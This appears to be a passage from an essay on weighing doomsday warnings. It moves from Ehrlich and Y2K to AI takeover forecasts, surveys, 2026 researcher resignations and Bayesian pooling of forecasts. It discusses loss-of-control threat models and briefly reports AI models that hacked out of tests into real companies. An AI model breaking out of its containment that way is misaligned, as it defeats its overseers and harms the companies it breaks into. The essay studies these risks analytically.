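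Ehrlich had reason to worry, because India had suffered severe droughts in 1965 and 1966 and depended on American grain. But new varieties of wheat, along with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

The dates don't fit well with the claim, sometimes made by Ehrlich's defenders, that the book's warning helped to prevent the famine. Norman Borlaug had begun breeding the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and Indian farmers were already planting it when the book came out. Ehrlich had also written that the famines would come in spite of any emergency programme, so if such programmes did prevent them, that part of the forecast was wrong too.

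Ehrlich was not a lone warner. Other writers had predicted famine by 1975, and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2013) about Green's 26 alarms lists the famine forecasts of the 1960s among those that leading scientists had supported. Ehrlich worked at a recognised institution, but *The Population Bomb* was a campaigning book, not a research report, so its source would not have counted in its favour under Mazur's test.

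In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over the next ten years. Ehrlich chose the metals, and all five prices fell. The bet had a deadline, but it is weaker evidence than the famines that never happened, because metal prices swing widely and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods.

### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The Canadian computer consultant Peter de Jager publicised the danger in a 1993 article, when few managers took it seriously. By 1999 the warning had become the consensus. Estimates of the worldwide repair cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

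Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American spy satellite system stopped processing images for several days, and a computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. These failures confirm that the Y2K bug was real, but they don't show how much damage it would have done without the repairs.

One way to judge how grave the danger was is to look at the countries that did little to prepare, as the essay on self-defeating prophecies suggested. Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States and also had few serious problems. Suppose someone thought the danger equally likely to be grave or minor, and put the chance of widespread failures in unprepared countries at 80% if it was grave and 10% if it was minor. A quiet January in those countries would lower the probability that the danger had been grave from 50% to 18%.

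The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Russia depended less on computers and both countries used imported software that its makers had already repaired. Suppose the danger was grave, but these differences reduced the chance of widespread failures from 80% to 40%. The quiet January would then lower the estimated probability of grave danger only to 40%. The evidence suggests that some of the money was wasted, particularly on minor systems whose owners could have waited to see what broke. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

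Programmers could find year-2000 faults by taking a copy of a bank's payroll system, setting its clock forward to 2000 and seeing whether it still worked. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance that such faults would cause a severe worldwide recession at 70%, but the recession did not happen. Programmers could not check his forecast by testing a copy of a program, because it depended on how many systems would fail together and how quickly people could repair them.

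### What the engineers could measure

Ray knew how far the shuttle's joint opened under pressure, and TEPCO's engineers knew that a 15.7-metre wave would cover ground 10 metres high. Other engineers could repeat these measurements and calculations without deciding whether to trust the warner. Each warning also identified the part that might fail, so remedies cost far less than abandoning the shuttle or nuclear power.

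Ehrlich had reliable figures too, but mostly for how many people would need food. His forecast also depended on how much farmers could grow, and he underestimated how quickly they would adopt better seeds. Unlike a forecast about a joint that opens under pressure, a broad forecast about a society has to allow for how people will respond when they expect a crisis.

Measurements can mislead when they come from something other than the system at risk. The saccharin warning began when sound research at recognised institutions showed that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. According to Hansen and Tickner, scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people. Hansen and Tickner also discuss the 1998 paper that started the alarm over the MMR vaccine. It appeared in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, but described only 12 children, and large studies later found no link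 between the vaccine and autism.

Even good measurements of one part seldom show that a whole system will collapse. The Challenger accident did not spread beyond the space programme, and the worst effects of the Fukushima accident stayed within one region. Anyone who warns of a systemic crisis also has to show how the failure would spread. De Jager was right about the faulty dates, but Yardeni overestimated the damage they would do to the world economy.

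## What the record of AI risk warnings shows so far

Yardeni gave a date for his recession, so people could soon tell that the forecast had failed. Warnings that AI could kill everyone seldom include a date, but the people who give them have also made shorter-range forecasts, many of which can now be checked. They warn that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, which is a separate danger from the fall in AI shares that Burry warned of.

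For years, few people warned publicly about AI risk. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the seven living people on Clarke and Eddy's list of warners.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 to 2008

Yudkowsky's first forecast of doom was about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. In it, he guessed that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it virtually certain that somebody would misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet. He hoped superintelligent AI would come first. According to Garfinkel, this was a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

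In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute began designing Flare, a programming language for building it, and promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel saw little sign that any of this work had been useful to later AI research.

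Both forecasts meet the four conditions for scoring a warning, and both failed.

The forecasts Yudkowsky made in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson are harder to score. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement": a few programmers would find some deep insights and, with little computing power, write a program that could improve its own code and soon surpass everyone. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, and that the AI might need years to reach the critical point. Garfinkel considers even this milder version extreme.

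Hanson argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and modern AI systems have needed enormous amounts of both. But he also praised CYC, whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, an approach that now looks like a dead end.

Yudkowsky was right, earlier than almost anyone, that AI would become very powerful, but he was mostly wrong about how it would happen. The mistake matters because the danger he described depended partly on surprise. If a small team could build a superintelligence unnoticed, nobody would have time to prepare. Instead, companies are spending years building giant data centres, which governments and rivals can hardly fail to notice.

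### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published these examples in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued only that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the question for a long time.

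Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, which makes them much weaker evidence. Suppose one forecaster is right in 70% of confident forecasts and another in 20%. If each makes only two forecasts, the better one gets both wrong 9% of the time and the worse one 64% of the time, so two misses are about seven times as likely from the worse forecaster. But if each makes 20 forecasts and a critic looks for misses, the critic will find at least two by the better forecaster more than 99% of the time. Two misses found that way are almost no evidence that a forecaster is the worse one. Remembering only a warner's failures introduces the same selection bias as remembering only the successes.

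Yudkowsky's misses probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Garfinkel later explained that old papers and mailing lists had given him the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then realised he could not show they were typical. He conceded that his main conclusion needed more support and that he might drop one example. But he stood by the nanotechnology case, because Yudkowsky had helped to found an organisation and worked for years on the basis of that belief. Nobody has time to do that for 20 forecasts, so misses of this kind count for more than stray remarks.

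In the comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that people who break new ground have to accept a mixed record, and that those with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but said that after correcting for this he would still trust Yudkowsky more than almost anyone else about which ideas deserve examination. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's overall view a 15% or 20% chance of being right.

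Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker may still give unreliable probabilities. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of doom was nearer 5% or 99%. He added later that pioneers can become attached to their theories, and that some are early only because they are too quick to believe things. People who first dismiss an idea and later accept it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel would still give pioneers some extra weight, all else being equal.

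The two also disagreed about how much precise probabilities matter. Ngo thought that an estimate twice as high as it should be would rarely change a grant decision. Another commenter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, pointed out that the difference can be far larger than a factor of two. Preventing a pandemic from causing extinction is worthwhile only if AI does not kill everyone anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 99.99% must divide the value of that work by 10,000, while someone who puts it at 50% need only halve it.

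Ngo's best evidence was that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's view over the previous decade. But many of its members had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky or from people he had persuaded. Garfinkel suspected that some were deferring to Yudkowsky, directly or indirectly. If so, their agreement was partly an informational cascade and added less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have.

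### The 2022 tournament

A tournament held in the same year tested a wider group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. They were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the forecasters had done badly on AI:

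| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

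The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. Treating them as a single observation gives a factor of about 3.

In early 2022 Yudkowsky also put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, put it below 8%. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least 2, and over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 7. Garfinkel could not take this success into account because he wrote his list of misses before it happened.

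The experts may have expected more change of every kind. They also expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further from the truth on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

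The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether more accurate forecasters took a particular view of extinction. It found that correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither side can claim that better forecasters agree with it.

Participants who were very worried about AI and those who were not disagreed strongly about extinction, but they gave similar answers on 45 shorter-range indicators. If both groups expect much the same from the next three years, their scores for those years may not show which group is right about the rest of the century.

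According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about extinction caused by AI, with medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

Some of this gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The form of the question also matters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The format probably affects experts less, but nobody had tested how much less.

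### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Most forecasters went on underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
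| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

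The last forecast came from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had also thought such a solution unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In this case the specialists' consensus was wrong by almost 30 years, and a forecaster who used it to dismiss Schmidt would have made the same mistake.

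Todd's title overstates the case a little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of one-year forecasts in which several medians were close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People who follow the field seem able to forecast a year ahead fairly well, but their errors grow quickly after that.

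*AI 2027* was one of the forecasts that did well. In this 2025 scenario, AI takes over much of AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. Many readers thought the pace was absurd. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that ratio held, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

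But a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether it will take over, meaning that it gains power people cannot take back. The chance of a takeover depends on both:

P(takeover) = P(very capable AI) × P(takeover if AI is very capable)

Suppose that in 2022 an optimist and a pessimist both thought very capable AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. The optimist thought such an AI would have a 10% chance of taking over and the pessimist 90%, so their estimates of a takeover were 3% and 27%. After four years of progress, both raise the chance of very capable AI arriving by 2030 to 90%, which brings their takeover estimates to 9% and 81%. Both should be three times as worried, but they still differ by a factor of nine. Todd's results are evidence only about whether very capable AI will arrive, and most of the disagreement over AI risk is about whether it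 would take over.

The warners also deserve some extra credit on the second term, because people who were right about capabilities may understand AI better than people who were wrong. But the tournament gives little reason to make this adjustment large.

### How the warning gained company

Yudkowsky may always have been less alone than he looked. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for instance by causing human extinction. When the group surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median estimates for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Researchers' private estimates had changed little, but far more of them were now willing to speak publicly. In May 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence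 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Automated AI research is a version of the self-improving program that Yudkowsky described in 2008, except that it needs large companies and huge amounts of computing power. The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such research. They did not give a probability of disaster or call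 for an immediate pause.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked there on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

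Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Christiano also agreed, although he had argued for years that Yudkowsky expected too sudden a change. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

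The newest survey suggests that support for a slowdown has spread well beyond a few companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Their reasons could include job losses and misuse, so the result does not mean that half of them expect an AI takeover. Worried researchers may also be more likely to respond.

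All this agreement is stronger evidence if people reached their views independently. Hubinger worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, before he joined Anthropic, and Christiano had debated Yudkowsky for years. The 1,171 employees work in the same few buildings, see the same internal results and could read one another's names before signing, so their signatures are not 1,171 independent pieces of evidence. Hinton, by contrast, spent decades building neural networks. He said in 2023 that he had thought AI more capable than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, until recent systems changed his mind. By Garfinkel's reasoning, that change of mind is better evidence than the agreement of another early believer.

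Unlike Yudkowsky in 1999, the employees can observe systems that their companies have not released, and many own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Some critics suspect that talk of doom is meant to advertise how powerful the products are. That motive might explain a vague remark by a chief executive, but it seems an unlikely reason for Hubinger to admit that his company had no plan.

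### Views that are still in the minority

Serious concern about AI is now common among the people who build it, but near-certainty is not. These are some of the estimates that people have stated publicly:

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 2022 | 3% chance of the same |
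| Garfinkel | 2022 | Low-to-mid single digits for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | Virtually 100% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone |
| Hubinger | 2026 | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade |
| Christiano | 2026 | "High risk" of takeover within three years |

Hubinger's 10% estimate is far from Yudkowsky's 99%, though it sounds like support for him. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 99% is 99 to 1, which is nearly 900 times as high. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 to 262, so Hubinger's odds are only about 29 times theirs. Measured by the evidence needed, moving from the superforecasters' estimate to 10% covers about a third of the distance to Yudkowsky's. The comparison is rough because Hubinger was estimating the risk over ten years and the superforecasters over nearly eighty.

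Short deadlines are also unusual. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, quotes Coxon's warning of "a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future". Christiano's three-year deadline is more precise, though he did not say what probability he meant by "high". The many people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not commit to a date. A forecaster who cites them in support of Coxon's or Yudkowsky's view is therefore citing people who agreed only to a weaker claim.

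### What the sceptics argue

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and governments to adopt AI slowly too, because people have to change how they work and learn which uses are safe. They think this leaves time to keep AI under control by familiar means, such as audits, limits on access and backup systems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast their view with that of *AI 2027* and stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warn readers against adopting their view just because a new model is disappointing.

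Fast progress on benchmarks therefore does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Their forecast about adoption has held up quite well, since Todd agrees that AI has so far had no large effect on employment or economic output. Their argument is weakest where it infers safety from slow adoption. If an AI that automates research inside one company escaped its developers' control, it would not matter how few other companies had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even a very capable system needs access and resources to gain power over the world, and that people can withhold both. Nobody has tested whether people can do this with a system much more capable than its operators.

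David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that the technology is real, but he calls the future its promoters describe vaporware, meaning a product that a company announces and never delivers. He complains that the label "AI" now covers spam filters, the most advanced models and things that do not exist. A listener can then give the predicted superintelligence some of the credibility that working products have earned. This is a fair warning against confusing capabilities with takeover. But the most advanced models can now do some of what forecasters in 2024 thought was decades away, such as solving famous problems in mathematics.

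Kohout, who has built and studied AI, looks for the source of such warnings in the ideologies of the technology industry. Researchers who share an ideology may also share its mistakes, so their warnings may amount to fewer independent opinions than the number of researchers suggests, though explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false.

Other critics point to the warners' failed forecasts. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake and argues that AI has made such workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. The failed forecast is good evidence that Hinton overestimated how quickly hospitals change and how much of a radiologist's job is reading scans. Narayanan and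 Kapoor would expect this kind of error. The forecast is weaker evidence about loss of control, which does not depend on how hospitals organise their work.

### Does the failure of past doomsday forecasts count?

A broader version of this argument is that people have always predicted the end of the world and been wrong. Every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed has failed, but survivors would see that record whether such warnings were usually sound or usually foolish, because no one would be left to count a forecast that came true. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

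This reply works only for forecasts of extinction. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not come, but if they had, plenty of people would have survived to see them. Philosophers disagree about how well the reply works even for extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot dead, but can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival may be some evidence that the dangers were small.

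Even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, the record reveals little about small risks. Suppose 20 serious forecasts of extinction have failed. The chance of all 20 failing is 12% if each had a 10% chance of coming true, 82% if each had a 1% chance, and 98% if each had a 0.1% chance. Twenty failures are therefore good evidence against the view that such warnings come true one time in ten, but they are little help in distinguishing one time in a hundred from one in a thousand, since the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. A 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of precaution.

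Survivors can learn more from whether the predicted steps toward disaster happened than from their own survival. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast failed because the machines did not exist in 2010. People could have observed harmless machines, so their absence counts against his judgment of the technology. The AI warning has already got further, because machines have reached a level in mathematics and programming that critics used to say was decades away. People still disagree about whether such systems would try to take control and whether humans could stop them.

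Christiano's forecast will be partly testable, because a takeover need not kill everyone. If by "high risk" he meant 30%, he would give three years without a takeover a 70% chance, while someone who put the risk at 1% would give them a 99% chance. If no takeover happened by November 2029, the odds that Christiano was right rather than the other person would fall by only about 30%. If he had said 99% instead, they would fall by a factor of 99.

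## How a forecaster should adjust for a lone AI warning

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI laboratory and announces that a catastrophe is likely within three years. A forecaster can restate the claim so that it can be scored, then choose a starting probability. The forecaster can then ask what the researcher has seen that others have not, estimate a likelihood ratio, and write down in advance what would change the answer. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a real case of this kind, although he gave no number or date.

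### Restating the claim

A forecaster who does not know which event the researcher means by "catastrophe" could be wrong about the starting probability by a factor of 30. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it came at all, had a one in four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the experts' estimates for 2030 were 1% or lower.

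"Likely" is just as vague, since it could mean anything from 51% to 99%. In this example, the researcher, when asked, gives a 99% probability that more than 10% of humanity will die because of AI by the end of 2029. A takeover that killed few people would not count, so a researcher who also expects one should make that a separate claim.

### Choosing a starting probability

AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there is no past frequency to start from. Failed forecasts of extinction only rule out high probabilities, and Mazur's 42% for health scares is for a different kind of danger. That leaves the expert consensus as the starting point. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of the catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical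 tasks. A forecaster who thinks the two scenarios equally likely should start at 0.54%. One who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should start at 0.17%, and one who gives it a 90% chance should start at 0.91%.

These experts, from the panel introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), may expect too little of AI. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved a problem of that difficulty in September 2026. The experts have also been slow to change their minds: their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale in nine months, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Those are good reasons to put more weight on rapid progress, but even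 certainty about rapid progress would raise the starting probability only to 1%, unless the forecaster also thinks the experts underestimate how dangerous such AI would be.

A forecaster could also start from the views of safety researchers inside the laboratories. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out to about 3% over three years if the risk is spread evenly. But Hubinger has seen much of what a departing colleague has seen. A forecaster who starts at 3% has therefore already counted most of the evidence behind the warning, and should change the estimate very little on hearing it. The example below starts at 0.5%, with 0.2% and 1% as alternatives.

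### What the researcher has seen

Some of the evidence a warner cites will be public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, supported Coxon and pointed to AI models that had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. The public learned of these break-ins only after the expert survey closed, so a forecaster may want to raise the starting probability slightly to account for them, but should not then raise it again because the researcher mentions them.

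Many of Coxon's accusations were about how the companies behave, such as that they were racing each other. Colleagues can confirm accusations like these, and two did. But a company can be reckless for years without causing a disaster, so such evidence should change a forecaster's estimate less than a worrying test result would.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Perhaps people worry more as they see more. The most worried people may also have joined early and had the longest time to be promoted, in which case their seniority is not evidence about the danger.

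The forecaster should ask a researcher who gives a lone warning what they saw and who else saw it. Insiders can know about systems long before outsiders do. For example, OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A confidentiality agreement may stop the researcher from describing a test, but a colleague with the same access may be able to say whether it took place.

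### A range for the likelihood ratio

Nolan notes that several researchers have left AI companies with similar warnings over the past few years. The news that somebody has done so again is therefore weak evidence, and it can even be reassuring. Suppose that two researchers a year would resign with such a warning if no catastrophe were coming, and four a year if one were, with each deciding independently. These are the likelihood ratios for different numbers of resignations in a year:

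| Resignations in the year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 8.7 |

A single resignation lowers the estimated probability of a catastrophe here because a laboratory heading for one would probably have had more resignations. Real resignations are not independent, since one can encourage another, so six of them should change the estimate by less than the table shows.

What the researcher reveals matters more. If the announcement contains only arguments that the forecaster has already read, the ratio is about 1. If it describes an alarming internal test and a colleague confirms the result, the forecaster might think such a result 10 times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise. While the details are unclear, 3 is a reasonable guess, though it is a judgment and not a measurement. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2029 is then:

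| Starting probability | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

The central estimate triples, from 0.5% to 1.5%, but remains far below the researcher's 99%. Moving from 0.5% to 99% would take a likelihood ratio of about 20,000, and it is hard to think of a test on an AI system whose result would be that much more likely before a catastrophe than at any other time.

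### Pooling six forecasts

A forecaster could instead ask several people for their own probabilities and combine them. Suppose five people answer 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and the researcher's 99% makes six. The result depends enormously on the method:

| Method | Result | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.5% | Some answers may be wild, and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | The forecasters have all seen the same evidence |
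| Average | 18% | One forecaster is right, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Multiplying the evidence | 99.9% | Each has separate evidence and has judged it correctly |

To find the geometric mean, the forecaster turns each probability into odds, multiplies the six together and takes the sixth root, which gives odds of about 1 to 14.5. The last method assumes that everyone started at 1%, so the three people who still say 1% add no evidence. The 2% and 5% answers multiply the odds by about 2 and 5, and the researcher's answer multiplies them by 9,801.

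*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to explain why no single method of combining forecasts is always right. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each now puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is two-thirds. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined forecast is three-quarters. The experts' forecasts are the same in both cases, so a listener has to know where they came from to combine them correctly.

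Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, make the same point about a wider set of rules and show why tests can miss the difference. Given forecasts of 30% and 80%, four common rules return different numbers, but all are above 50%. For a rare catastrophe, the decision may depend on whether the chance is above 5%, and the median and the geometric mean of the six forecasts fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

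A determined forecaster could also exploit a weakness in each method. If the researcher said 99.99% instead of 99%, the geometric mean would double to 13%, although the average would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The average treats the researcher as having a one in six chance of being right. A forecaster who thought that chance was only 1% would estimate about 3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging for a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. That describes some disputes, but few people would trust the researcher exactly as much as each of the other five.

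### What research on pooling can settle

On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds has usually done slightly better than the average or the median. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which it did even better after extremizing, which means moving the result further from 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains why this helps. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the pooled forecast tends to be too close to 50%, and moving it slightly further away is more likely to improve it than to make it worse.

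The adjustment is risky when the event is rare. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns the six forecasters' 6.5% into 1.8%. But if they all started at 1%, they moved upward to reach 6.5%, and a timid group should have moved further. Applying the same power to the change in odds from 1% gives about 15%. The choice between 1.8% and 15% depends on the starting probability, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

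The weight given to each forecaster often matters more than the formula for combining their forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. The forecasters in each group had more than 1,000 questions in common, and the researchers used earlier questions to set each AI's weight. In 11 groups, at least one weighted pair of weaker forecasters did as well as or better than the strongest one. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help.

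None of this can settle questions about extinction. There are no earlier human extinctions to show how much weight a warning deserves, and accuracy on ordinary questions has so far revealed little about who is right about extinction. It also takes many outcomes to tell two small probabilities apart, and human extinction can happen only once. Among 100 independent events, one or two should happen if each has a 1.5% chance, compared with six or seven if each has a 6.5% chance.

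### Warnings that share a source

If nine colleagues resign and repeat the researcher's warning, the forecaster should not multiply the odds by 3 ten times. They have probably seen the same tests and discussed them over the same lunches, so if one is mistaken the others probably are too. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small number. When n sources are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, the equivalent number is:

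n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.6, ten warners are worth 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. A thousand would still be worth less than 1.7, because the number can never exceed 1/r. The effect on the estimate is dramatic:

| Correlation between ten warners | Equivalent independent warners | Chance of catastrophe, starting at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 8.9% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.7% |

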